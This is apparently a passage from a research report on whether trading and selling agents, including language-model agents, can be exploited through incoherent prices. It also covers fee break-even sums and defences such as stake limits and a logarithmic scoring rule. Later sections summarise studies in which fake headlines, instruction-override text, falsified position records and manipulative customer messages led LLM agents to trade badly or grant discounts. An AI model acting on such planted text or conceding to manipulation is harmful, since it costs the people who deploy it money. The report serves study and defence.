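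A sure loss in an agent's trading records doesn't prove that its prices were incoherent, because selling a position at a loss can leave the same record. On Kalshi, an agent exits a YES position by buying NO, and the exchange then cancels the pair and pays $1. If the agent bought YES at $0.60 and the price later fell, it might pay $0.55 for NO to limit its losses. It would then have spent $1.15 to receive $1.00, just as it would have in a Dutch book.

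Such exits were common in Prediction Arena. Each model made a profit on only 19% to 32% of its early exits, so for most exits the two sides together cost at least $1. A search for expensive pairs would flag most of these exits even if no agent had contradicted itself.

The investigator therefore needs to know when and why the agent made each purchase. Two purchases in the same decision cycle would be strong evidence of incoherence if the agent described each as a good bet in its own right. A purchase that followed a change in the news, and that the agent described as closing a position, would not be strong evidence, because changing one's mind isn't a contradiction. An exploiter can still profit from a change that is predictable, as in the trades around the inflation report. Zhang and colleagues kept the models' reasoning for every cycle, so someone could run this check on their data.

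An agent that buys both sides of a market at once typically loses the 2 to 5 cents between the buying and selling prices. By a rough calculation, it would have to spend its whole account on such pairs five to eleven times to lose 20% of its money, before fees. That much contradictory buying would be easy to find in records of a few hundred trades.

Proving exploitation also requires showing that the same party sold the agent both halves of a sure loss, and did so repeatedly. Otherwise, the agent may have bought them from two unrelated traders, each making an ordinary bet that could lose. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so an outsider could look for an account that repeatedly took the other side of the agent's trades. On Kalshi, an investigator would need the exchange's own records.

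## Have automated traders been exploited through the way they set prices?

In the winter of 2007–08, the Oslo stock exchange's surveillance system flagged two day traders who kept buying shares from an automated trader and selling them back to it minutes later at a higher price. The two, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, didn't know each other and had found the weakness separately. The automated trader belonged to Timber Hill, which Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* describes as a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers. It ran on fixed rules, not a language model, but this is the closest documented case to the kind of exploitation this report examines.

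### How the two traders made their money

Timber Hill's program was a market maker. It offered to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, aiming to earn the difference. According to Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, the program changed both prices after each trade, regardless of how many shares had been traded. Someone who bought a handful of shares could therefore push up its prices just like someone who bought a large block.

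The traders worked in three stages:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's normal selling price, and the program raised its prices.
2. They bought several much smaller lots, and the program raised its prices again after each one.
3. When the program's buying price was high enough, they sold all the shares back to it.

They also did the reverse, selling a block of shares first, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back. They had to finish either version within minutes, before other traders disturbed the pattern. Both versions worked because few people traded these shares, which were in the energy company Hafslund and the shipping companies Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell.

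Before brokerage fees, Veiby made 243,000 kroner in 42 episodes and Larsen made 156,442 kroner in 30. Together they made roughly $70,000, or about 5,500 kroner per episode, though they sometimes lost money.

The weakness wasn't hard to find. Information Age reported that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." The program therefore met all four conditions for practical exploitation: its prices conflicted, it traded at them, outsiders could find the conflict, and the profits exceeded the costs.

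### Conviction and acquittal

Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. Veiby received a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, according to TradeWinds, and the court confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner from them. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal three to two in May 2012.

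All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the legal definition of manipulation, because the small purchases gave a false impression of demand for the shares and produced artificial prices. The majority decided, with some doubt, that the law wasn't meant to punish such trades. Expert witnesses had said that the market accepted them. The men had acted openly and on a small scale, and Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices this way. Høyesterett added that a firm may sensibly choose a program with such a weakness and treat the losses as a business cost, since a better program might cost more.

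One of the dissenting judges argued that a human trader would soon have noticed the constant losses and changed tactics. The program couldn't correct itself, so the two men could carry on for months, until someone responsible for the program found the fault. An AI agent that keeps no record of its results could be exploited in the same way, unless its owner reads the trading records.

The prosecution accused the men of misleading the market as a whole, not Timber Hill, according to slides from Norway's financial regulator (Finanstilsynet, 2010). Laws against misleading the market may therefore give the owner of an exploited agent little help if nobody else is affected.

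### A round trip with numbers

A simplified version of the trade shows where the money comes from. Suppose a program charges no fees and will buy or sell any number of shares at a single price, initially 100. After each order, whatever its size, the program raises the price by 0.10 if someone bought and lowers it by 0.10 if someone sold.

| Exploiter's orders | Price per share | Cash received or paid | Quote afterwards |
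|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares in one order | 100.00 | −100,000.00 | 100.10 |
| Buy 10 shares, one at a time | 100.10 to 101.00 | −1,005.50 | 101.10 |
| Sell 1,010 shares in one order | 101.10 | +102,111.00 | 101.00 |
| Total | | +1,105.50 | |

The exploiter ends with no shares and a profit of 1,105.50, almost all of it from the first 1,000 shares. The ten single shares cost only about 1,000 altogether, but buying them raised the price of every other share by 1.00.

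The quote is now 101.00, and the exploiter can profit by bringing it back down. They sell 1,000 borrowed shares in one order and ten more one at a time, then buy all 1,010 back in one order at 99.90. This earns another 1,105.50 and returns the quote to 100. The program has the same shares and the same quote as at the start, but it has lost 2,211, and the exploiter can repeat the trades.

This is a money pump, because the program accepts every trade at its current price and ends up with the same holdings but less money. Its prices are consistent at any one moment but conflict over time, as they did for the agent that reacted predictably to an inflation report. That agent's exploiter had to wait for the news, but here the exploiter's own orders change the price.

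A half-spread protects the program less than it protects an agent against an ordinary Dutch book. With a half-spread of 0.60, the exploiter pays 0.60 more for each share bought and receives 0.60 less for each share sold, and so loses 106.50 on the trades in the table. But if the exploiter places twenty single-share orders instead of ten, the trades make 897. Larsen and Veiby overcame Timber Hill's spread this way, repeating the small purchases until its buying price was high enough for them to sell at a profit.

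### Which price changes rule out a profitable round trip

A market maker has good reason to raise its price after a purchase, since the buyer may know something it doesn't. Whether it can be exploited depends on how far it moves the price. Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, consider markets in which a trade's lasting effect on the price depends only on the trade's size. They prove that unless this effect is proportional to size, a trader who can make enough trades can profit on average from some round trip, a series of trades that ends with the holdings it began with.

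Their proof constructs the round trips:

- If buying moves the price further than selling the same amount, the trader buys a fixed amount many times and then sells it in the same way. The profit grows roughly with the square of the number of trades, so it eventually outweighs fixed costs.
- If large orders move the price more per share than small ones, the trader buys in large orders and sells one share at a time.
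- If small orders move the price more per share, the trader buys one share at a time and sells in large orders.

Timber Hill's program was an extreme case of small orders moving prices too much. The two traders improved on the textbook strategy by buying most of their shares before pushing the price up.

Proportional price changes aren't enough to prevent exploitation. Suppose a program moves its quote by 0.0001 per share but fills each order at the old quote. An exploiter can buy 1,000 shares at 100, which raises the quote to 100.10, and immediately sell them back for a profit of 100. Huberman and Stanzl show that no round trip is profitable on average if price changes are proportional, buyers and sellers are treated alike, and the price of each order includes at least half of the change it causes. If this program filled every order halfway between its old and new quotes, the trades in the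 table would break even.

The rule also has to stay the same over time, or at least not become much more generous. In one of the paper's examples, each share traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods but doesn't move it in the third. Someone who buys ten shares in each of the first two periods and sells all twenty in the third makes 100 on average.

These are average profits because the model includes news and other people's trades, either of which can make a round trip unprofitable. The profit is certain only in a market with no other traders, such as the one in the table.

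Later studies have tested how far the result extends. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) argues that the total lasting effect of a large order can grow less than proportionally with its size without making round trips profitable. A curved relation between order size and price in market data therefore doesn't prove that a money pump exists. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (2026) examines a family of models in which the effect of each trade fades over time, and finds that proportional impact is still the only kind that rules out profitable round trips. One of its strategies switches rapidly between buying and selling at different speeds, which leaves a net effect on the price even though the purchases and sales cancel out.

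An exploiter may not need to work out the rule. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a program by trial and error in a simulated market. The market's rule was a little better than Timber Hill's, since an order a thousand times larger would have moved the price only about twice as far. The program had 21 trading periods and had to start and finish with no shares.

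When prices fluctuated moderately, it found profitable round trips without being given the rule. It also beat a method that knew the form of the rule but had to estimate its numbers from the same amount of data. When prices were calmer, that method's estimates were accurate and it did better. When prices fluctuated a lot, neither found a profitable strategy. Market noise can therefore hide a weakness from an exploiter, though the shares Larsen and Veiby chose had few other traders to create that noise.

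Whether a language-model agent is vulnerable to this pump depends on what it learns about its own trades. An agent with no record of them doesn't change its price when someone buys, so nobody can push the price up. A record of past trades protects an agent from some money pumps, but if the record omits trade sizes, the agent can't adjust its price in proportion and may repeat Timber Hill's mistake.

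### Contradictory prices on Polymarket

Traders have also profited from prices that contradict each other at the same moment, as in a Dutch book. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of arbitrage in Polymarket's records of events that ended between April 2024 and April 2025.

*Market rebalancing arbitrage* uses contracts on a single event. If exactly one of three candidates will win, and YES contracts on them cost 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, a trader can buy all three for 0.95 and collect 1.

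*Combinatorial arbitrage* uses contracts from two related events. One event might be which party wins a state, and the other the margin of victory. Suppose only the two main parties can win, YES contracts on all the possible Republican margins cost 0.50 in total, and YES on a Democratic win costs 0.45. Buying the whole set costs 0.95 and pays 1 whichever party wins.

To find combinatorial arbitrage, a trader first has to know which events are related. Saguillo and colleagues gave pairs of events to an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek and asked it to list every combination of outcomes that could occur. If the list was shorter than it would be for unrelated events, they treated the pair as related. Among more than 46,000 pairs of political events that ended on the day of the 2024 US election, the model identified 1,576 as related. An automatic check for a usable relation reduced these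 to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. The model made the search manageable, but a trader who had relied on it without checking would have bought many sets that did not guarantee a profit.

Saguillo and colleagues estimated profits by looking for accounts that had built offsetting positions within about an hour, and found a total of about $40 million. Pairs of YES and NO on one question accounted for $10.6 million, sets of contracts from one event for $29 million, and related events for only about $95,000. The ten most successful accounts made $8.2 million in total. The top account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 per transaction. The researchers call the biggest accounts' behaviour bot-like because those accounts traded so often, but don't establish that software ran them.

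### Why the $40 million estimate is probably too high

Prices can change a lot in an hour. A trader who buys YES at 0.45, sees some news and buys NO at 0.50 half an hour later leaves the same record as one who saw both prices at the same time, even though the first trader risked a price change between the two purchases. Saguillo and colleagues also counted sets of contracts that left out unlikely outcomes, after adding an estimate of what the missing contracts would have cost. A trader holding such a set loses if one of the missing outcomes happens.

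Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter criteria to the same period and found $291,424, about a hundredth of the $29 million. They counted a set only if the trader completed it within ten minutes, or bought NO contracts and converted them with Polymarket's tool within about ten seconds. If exactly one of three candidates will win, NO contracts on two of them pay at least $1 together, and $2 if the third candidate wins. A trader can therefore exchange the pair for $1 and a YES contract on the third candidate before the result is known.

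They left out pairs of YES and NO on a single question because they doubt that this kind of arbitrage exists on Polymarket. An offer to sell YES at 0.40 there is also an offer to buy NO at 0.60. If someone else offers to sell NO at 0.55, the exchange matches the two orders, so a third trader never gets the chance to buy both for 0.95. Gebele and colleagues checked more than 300 million messages from one week in May 2026 and found only 20 isolated mismatches between the two sides, which they attribute to errors in the data feed. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) did look for such pairs and found only seven exploitable episodes during games, across 3,042 markets.

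Over their whole sample, Gebele and colleagues estimate arbitrage profits of $1.12 million, 97% of it from strategies that used the conversion tool. The median conversion earned about $1 until July 2024 but only about $0.08 by early 2026, which suggests that more traders are competing for the same contradictions. The $1.12 million excludes 75 conversions that three accounts made within seven minutes in December 2025. These appeared to earn $381,748, but Gebele and colleagues suspect that they were coordinated transfers of money and not ordinary arbitrage. A sure profit in the trading records may therefore not mean that anyone was exploited.

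### Whose prices were inconsistent?

Profits from contradictory market prices don't show that any one trader was incoherent. In the example with three candidates, three different people may have offered the YES contracts at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. Each may have coherent beliefs but disagree with the others. The buyer of all three contracts is certain to gain 0.05, so the sellers together are certain to lose 0.05. No single seller is certain to lose, because two of them will keep the money they received and only the one who sold the winning candidate's contract will pay out 1.

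It would be a Dutch book against an agent only if one account had made all three offers. Both studies trace the accounts that profited but don't establish whether a single account made the conflicting offers. Their estimates therefore measure how much traders have earned from contradictions in a market as a whole. The studies also show that people look for such contradictions and act on them quickly, so an agent that posted contradictory offers on Polymarket would probably be noticed soon.

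Polymarket's earlier design is more like a single incoherent agent. Until late 2022, a formula set the price of each contract from the contents of a separate pool of money and contracts. The formula did not use the prices in other pools, even when the contracts concerned the same event. This resembles a language model that prices related questions in separate sessions.

Gebele and colleagues examined 51 events from that period, covering 235 contracts. Prices in different pools were often inconsistent with each other, sometimes for more than a day. In 19 of the events, 35 accounts put together 67 complete sets at a guaranteed profit, but they made only about $3,600 in total, or $54 per set. Taking the single best opportunity in every event would have earned only about $5,200. Even in this case, whoever funded the pools may not have borne the whole loss, because other traders' orders had pushed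 the prices out of line and those traders may have overpaid.

### Losses with other causes

Some well-known ways of taking money from trading software don't depend on inconsistent prices. In spoofing, a trader places large buy orders, waits for other traders' programs to raise their prices in response to the apparent demand, sells at the higher prices, and then cancels the orders. A program with coherent prices can still lose money this way, because it is responding reasonably to false evidence. Planting misleading text for an AI agent to read works similarly.

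Larsen and Veiby's orders were real, and each was filled at a price Timber Hill's program had offered. The distinction from deception isn't perfectly sharp, because the judges found that the small purchases also gave a misleading impression of demand. But the program would have lost just as much to someone who had announced the plan in advance, because its rule took no account of who was buying or why.

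Faulty software can cost traders far more than inconsistent prices. In November 2026, a US judge acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whom prosecutors had accused of stealing $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. That sum is more than 300 times what the two Norwegians made. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) says the case centered on a bug in a relay, software that passes batches of transactions to the computers that add them to a blockchain. Making every trader's prices coherent would not have fixed that bug.

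## What would an exploiter earn after costs, and are other attacks easier?

Larsen and Veiby made about 5,500 kroner per episode before brokerage fees. The guaranteed profits researchers have calculated for exploiting language models also exclude fees. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock test, they ranged from 0.0021 per contract for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, or $2.10 to $199 on 1,000 one-dollar contracts. An ordinary exchange fee would exceed the smaller profit but take only a small share of the larger one.

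### The break-even calculation

To turn these figures into income, we have to assume that the agent posts standing orders at its stated probabilities, on every event the Dutch book needs and for as many contracts as the exploiter wants. We also assume that the exploiter accepts those orders, holds the contracts to settlement and pays nothing at that point. Nobody has shown that either model would trade like this.

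Kalshi's *Trading Fees*, a schedule it filed with the US derivatives regulator in 2022, gives the fee in dollars for accepting an offer as

fee = 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up,

where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. The fee is highest at a price of 0.50, where it comes to 1.75 cents per contract. InGame (2026) reports the same 1.75 cents, and Allium's *Series Fee Changes*, a data company's record of Kalshi's fees, uses the same formula. Where Kalshi also charges the person who posted the offer, the rate is 0.0175 instead of 0.07. Kalshi's *Fees* warns that some markets have different fees.

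Polymarket uses the same kind of formula, with rates that depend on the subject. It planned to change these rates on 20 November 2026. Until then, the rate was 0.04 for finance and politics, 0.05 for economics and zero for geopolitics. It didn't charge people who posted offers.

The table shows what would remain of each profit on 1,000 contracts at a price of 0.50.

| Exchange and role of the exploiter | Rate | Fee | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
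|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, accepting offers | 0.07 | $17.50 | −$15.40 | $181.50 |
| Polymarket, accepting offers on finance | 0.04 | $10.00 | −$7.90 | $189.00 |
| Kalshi, posting offers where it charges for this | 0.0175 | $4.38 | −$2.28 | $194.62 |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | 0 | $0 | $2.10 | $199.00 |

The fee falls as the price approaches $0 or $1, but not fast enough to help the exploiter much. To break even against GPT-OSS-120B's average on Kalshi, the exploiter would need contracts priced below about 3 cents or above about 97 cents. The stock test had no prices that extreme. If returns follow a normal distribution, even the test's least likely events, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation, happen about one day in six, and the fee on such a contract is about 0.9 cents. Only six of the 100 cases allowed a profit of 1 cent or more, so even an exploiter who picked the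 best cases would find few worth trading.

The worked example with the three stock contracts also loses money on Kalshi. It earns $11.13 per 1,000 contracts before fees, and the fees are $14.61. At Polymarket's rate for finance, the fees would be $8.35 and the exploiter would keep $2.78.

An exploiter could try to avoid the fee by posting offers for the agent to accept, so that the agent pays the higher fee. But an agent that accounted for the fee would accept only better prices, which would shift the cost back to the exploiter. As with the half-spread, the exploiter's profit depends on the total gap between the price one side pays and the price the other receives.

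Brokers may charge more than the exchange. According to InGame, Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract regardless of the contract's price, or $20 on 1,000 contracts.

These results put the dividing line at around 2 cents per contract. Most of the conflicts that Filbry and colleagues chose as examples are above it, and so is the typical conflict of about 11 cents that Kotawala found when four models priced the same event. Conflicts among the prices given by a single model as consistent as GPT-OSS-120B are well below it.

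### What else reduces the profit

**Limits on trade size** cap what an exploiter can take from one agent. Suppose an agent with Prediction Arena's limit, 15% of a $10,000 account in any one market, traded at Gemini 2.5 Pro's prices for Donbas, 0.60 for the 70% contract and 0.80 for the 75% contract. It could buy 1,875 of the second contract for $1,500. An exploiter who sold it those and bought as many of the first contract from it would make at least $375 before fees, and there would be no fee if Polymarket treated the contracts as geopolitical. That is a good return for a few minutes' work, but the exploiter could make a living from the agent only if it made such mistakes regularly.

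Tying up capital until settlement matters little for contracts that settle tomorrow, but a lot for distant ones. GPT-OSS-120B's prices for events two to ten years away allowed a profit of about 0.0075 per contract. If the book needed three contracts and was sure to pay out $1, the exploiter would spend about $0.98 and earn 2.3% before fees. That is just over 1% a year over two years, or about 0.2% a year over ten. Interest can make up for this. Kalshi pays interest on a customer's whole balance, including open positions, according to whirligigbear's *A quick survey of prediction market fees*.

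Partly filled bets are a bigger danger, because an exploiter left with only some of the bets must pay to get out of them. If the gap between buying and selling prices is 2 cents, getting rid of one stranded contract costs as much as the average profit on nearly ten contracts against GPT-OSS-120B. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the profit on one contract would cover getting rid of ten. Kalshi's fees don't add to this problem, because it adjusts its rounding so that an order filled in pieces costs about as much as one filled at once, according to its *Fee Rounding* page.

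Big orders are easy to fill in a busy market. River Markets' *Kalshi Fees* describes an order for 50,000 contracts with slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price obtained) of 0.11 cents, though the fees came to $598. But this doesn't help an exploiter, who needs to trade against the agent's mispriced orders rather than other traders' sensibly priced offers.

**Searching** for incoherent prices is cheap if software can do it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the cost of one trading decision by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at about $0.0005. At that price, 14 questions about a stock would cost less than a cent, or about 70 cents with a model a hundred times as expensive. Checking that two contracts are related takes more work, as Saguillo and colleagues found with election events.

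Other arbitrageurs would look for the same conflicting prices, and competition seems to have already shrunk such profits on Polymarket. An exploiter might earn more from an agent that quotes prices privately, because competitors can't see its quotes.

Finally, someone may notice the exploit and respond, as Timber Hill did by changing its program. An exchange can also change its rules. Polymarket introduced a fee of up to about 3.15% on a 50-cent contract when fast traders were profiting from delays in its 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* says this exceeded the typical profit margin. Those traders were exploiting slow prices rather than incoherent ones, but the same fee would stop anyone whose margin was under 1.6 cents per contract.

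### What would make exploitation pay

The most obvious way to earn more is to find many copies of the same agent. Many of the agents that Robinhood's customers use run on the same few models. GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated its answers exactly, so copies that received the same prompt would probably make the same mistakes.

Using different models may not add much independence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

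Trading against many copies of an agent, or repeating the trades automatically, multiplies the exploiter's profit or loss after fees, so neither can make an unprofitable set of trades profitable. If 1,000 agents each traded 1,000 contracts at 0.50 on Kalshi, an exploiter would make $181,500 from copies of Mistral Small 3.2 but lose $15,400 on copies of GPT-OSS-120B. Copies do reduce the search effort per agent, because a conflict found once can be used against all of them.

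Choosing the wording of a request can make the attack profitable. Adding irrelevant notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold in some cases, to roughly $0.02 per contract, or $20 per 1,000 contracts. After Kalshi's highest fee, the exploiter would keep $2.50 of that, compared with a loss of $15.40 without the notes. The exploiter would also need an agent that quotes prices in conversation. Such an agent might trade outside an exchange, where there may be no fee and the exploiter could keep the whole $20.

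The most promising target would therefore be an agent that quotes prices on request, handles each customer in a separate session, runs on a weak model or several mismatched ones, and is deployed in many copies. But someone who can talk to an agent like this, or control what it reads, may have easier ways to take its money.

### Fake news

A false report can make an agent trade even if its prices are perfectly coherent. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested this with a GPT-4o-mini agent that traded 15 US stocks. The imagined attacker could only post text in public sources the agent checked for news. Across about 10,000 decisions in all their experiments, they compared what the agent did with and without the false text.

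Fabricated information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. Text meant to override its instructions worked only 14% of the time, because the agent kept to its goal of trading profitably. Two of the false reports changed its decision on every stock in every run. Small changes in presentation, with the claim unchanged, could reduce a report's success rate from 100% to zero.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a smaller test of the five strongest attacks, the success rate was 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labeled as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the items looked like ordinary headlines, as a real attacker's would.

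These success rates are far higher than anything researchers have shown for Dutch books, but the money is harder to collect. The agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each false item that encouraged it to buy led to about $16,000 of trades. Most of that money bought shares for the agent, so it wasn't lost. Wang and Saxena estimate that one agent's trades would cost it only $5 to $20 in slippage, and that someone who traded ahead of it might make about $10. They calculated this profit and did not measure it. The attacker would also need capital and access to a broker.

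Trading agents that were fed fake news didn't always end up worse off. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks and repeated the false reports throughout. Agents that read good news ended up with an average of $1,309 more than they would have had otherwise, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Agents that read bad news ended up $309 worse off. The attacker determined which way the agents traded, but this didn't guarantee anyone a profit, because that depended on how the market moved.

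This calculation could change if thousands of copies of an agent read the same post and traded within seconds, because their orders would move the price much further than one agent's would. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena found that three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. They then simulated a market with agents that behaved the same way, and with 400 agents the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use to interrupt sudden price moves never started in 300 runs.

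An attacker who had bet on a fall would profit greatly from such a crash. But the attacker would have to place the bet first, and would lose money if the agents ignored the headline or if real news pushed the price up. The attacker would also face legal risks, because regulators already treat this kind of deception as market manipulation. Norway's Supreme Court, by contrast, acquitted Larsen and Veiby.

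### False records and missing safeguards

An attacker who gets inside an agent's systems can do more damage than one who only posts news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of agent on a replay of US share prices from one October. One chose its own tools and actions, and the other followed a fixed sequence of steps. Each started with $5,000.

Fake news reduced the first agent's return for the month from 11.59% to 5.26%, which was less than the 7.81% it made without any news. Reversing the meaning of its instructions did more harm, cutting its return from 7.81% to 0.89% and increasing its trades from 47 to 391. The replay left out trading fees, which would have reduced the return further.

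The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own holdings. The software kept reporting that the second agent held shares it had already sold. The agent sold again and again, building up a large bet against a rising market, and lost 61.02% instead of gaining 0.91%. When the researchers falsely told the first agent it held none of one stock, it kept buying, and its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock went up.

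These results show that a false record of an agent's trades can be worse than no record. Yan and colleagues measured the agents' losses but not an attacker's gains. Someone who can tamper with an agent's account records might find it simpler to steal from the account directly.

Options can turn a small change in an order into a very large loss. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell, usually 100 shares, at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose an agent sells someone the right to sell it shares at $100, and protects itself by buying the right to sell them at $95. After paying for that protection, it keeps $1 per share and can lose at most $400. If misleading text persuades it to leave out the protection, it can lose up to $9,900. The agent's view of the share price hasn't changed, so a check on whether it is buying or selling would miss the problem.

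In October 2026, Wang and Saxena examined the documented safeguards of 26 systems that trade options or let agents do so (*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, 2026). None verified where its input text came from. Seventeen could trade without a person's approval, and 13 could incur unlimited losses, including six of the eight interfaces provided by brokers. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before an order went through, but only four enforced a maximum loss.

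The researchers didn't attack any of these systems, and a large loss for the agent doesn't guarantee a gain for the attacker. If the share price doesn't fall, the agent that left out its protection makes money. In one of the six kinds of attack they describe, the attacker profits directly by working out when an agent tends to trade, prompting it to place an order in an option that few people trade, and taking the other side at a favourable price.

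Of the attacks on trading agents described here, this one is most like exploiting incoherent prices, because the attacker chooses the trade and receives what the agent overpays. But the attacker ends up with an option whose value may fall. The profit is certain only if someone else will take the opposite trade at a better price, and that person is hardest to find when few people trade the option.

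### Talking an agent into a discount

Customers can profit from a selling or customer-service agent without needing a market. If an airline's agent wrongly grants a refund, the customer gains the full amount.

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 manipulative customer messages for ten kinds of business and sent them to five models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the customer. The messages succeeded about 56% of the time with airline support and 28% with hotel front desks, but only 2% to 6% in the three most resistant businesses, which included a second-hand marketplace. The success rate, adjusted for business type and judge, ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2.

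No money changed hands, and the models had no tools with which to issue a refund. Each message got only one reply, whereas a real customer could keep trying in new sessions. If every attempt had an independent 6.5% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time, though retrying would help less against a model that gives the same answer every time. But a company can require a person to approve refunds, or refuse to honour a promise its agent had no authority to make.

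Customers have persuaded an agent to give up real money. In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, and customers talked it into discounts just by asking. They didn't need to find contradictory prices or hold a set of bets.

A discount comes closer to a guaranteed profit than fake news does, although it isn't a Dutch book. The customer can't be sure that the agent will agree, but once it has agreed and the seller honours the price, a customer who wanted the item anyway has saved money whatever happens next. A single $20 discount is worth more than nine times what an exploiter could make from 1,000 contracts at GPT-OSS-120B's average prices, even on an exchange with no fees.

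## Can incoherent pricing be prevented?

Conflicting prices are easier to deal with than overly generous discounts. Software can detect a conflict without knowing which price is wrong, but a company has to decide which discounts are too generous. To reduce conflicts, the operator can restrict what the agent trades, correct its prices before it quotes them, or use a model trained to contradict itself less.

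### Trading rules

The simplest protection is a half-spread at least as large as the guaranteed profit per contract, which removes the Dutch book. An operator can estimate that profit in advance by running the linear program on the agent's answers, since the calculation doesn't need outcomes. The test should include remarks that customers might add. Such remarks raised the profit against GPT-OSS-120B about tenfold in some cases, so a half-spread based on prompts without them could be far too small.

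Stake limits cap the loss without changing the prices. If an agent pays $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 if rates are cut and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if they aren't, it loses $0.10 on each pair. Buying at most 100 of each limits its guaranteed loss to $10. The limit has to apply to all its customers together, because an exploiter can open several accounts. It also has to count earlier trades, or the exploiter can repeat the trades the next day.

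A shared record of open positions allows a more precise rule. Before each trade, ordinary software adds the new contract to those the agent already holds on related events and calculates the total gain or loss in every outcome. If the agent has bought the contract on a cut for 0.60 and is offered the contract on no cut for 0.50, buying both would lose it 0.10 whether or not there is a cut, so the software blocks the trade. It would allow the purchase at any price below 0.40. After a blocked trade, the agent still holds its first contract as an ordinary bet, and the exploiter holds the other side of that bet with no guaranteed profit.

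This check can fail in at least two ways. If it covers only the account's total, a separate bet that might pay $50 will hide the certain loss on the rate cut by making the total positive in some outcomes, so the software has to check each group of related events separately. If sessions update the record only after a delay, an exploiter can make both offers at the same time and have both accepted.

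The check can also block a sensible trade, such as buying the contract that pays if there is no cut to limit a loss after the news has changed. When the software detects a guaranteed loss, it should review the trade rather than block it automatically. It could have the model price all the related events again in a single request, which nearly eliminated the conflicts in Andrews and Sarkar's test, and allow the trade if it still makes sense at the new prices.

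### One formula for every price

An agent that offers to buy and sell can avoid conflicts by calculating all its prices from one formula. The best-known formula of this kind is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets. Suppose exactly one of *n* outcomes will happen, and let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders have bought from the market maker, minus any they have sold to it. The market maker keeps track of a single number, the cost function:

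*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which the trade raises *C*, or receives the amount by which it lowers *C*. The price of a very small purchase on outcome *i* is e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the prices always add to 1. The constant *b* determines how much trading it takes to move them.

The rate-cut market has *b* = 100, and both prices start at 0.50. The trader copies Larsen and Veiby by buying in two orders of different sizes and selling everything in one.

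| Trader's order | *C* afterwards | Trader pays | Price of a cut afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 69.31 | | 0.500 |
| Buy 30 contracts on a cut | 85.44 | 16.12 | 0.574 |
| Buy 10 more | 91.30 | 5.87 | 0.599 |
| Sell all 40 | 69.31 | −21.99 | 0.500 |

The trader gains nothing, because *C* depends only on how many contracts are outstanding. Any series of trades that returns to the same holdings therefore costs exactly zero, whatever the size or order of the trades. Buying one contract on every outcome also gains nothing, because it adds exactly 1 to *C* and the set pays exactly 1.

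The market maker can still lose money, but only up to a known limit. If all the prices start equal, *C* starts at *b* ln(*n*), so by the end the market maker has collected *C* − *b* ln(*n*). It owes *q*ᵢ to the holders of the winning contract. *C* can't be less than *q*ᵢ, because e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) is one of the terms in the sum, so the loss can't exceed *b* ln(*n*). This limit is $69.31 in the example, and would be $554.52 with the 256 outcomes of the four-day stock forecasts. The market maker is in effect paying for information, because traders collect this money by moving the prices towards the right answer.

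The protection covers only contracts that share a cost function. Prices of 0.60 and 0.50 allow a profit under the arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues because it treats each question as a separate market. Putting related questions into one market requires listing every possible outcome, and the list quickly becomes very long.

### Moving to the nearest coherent prices

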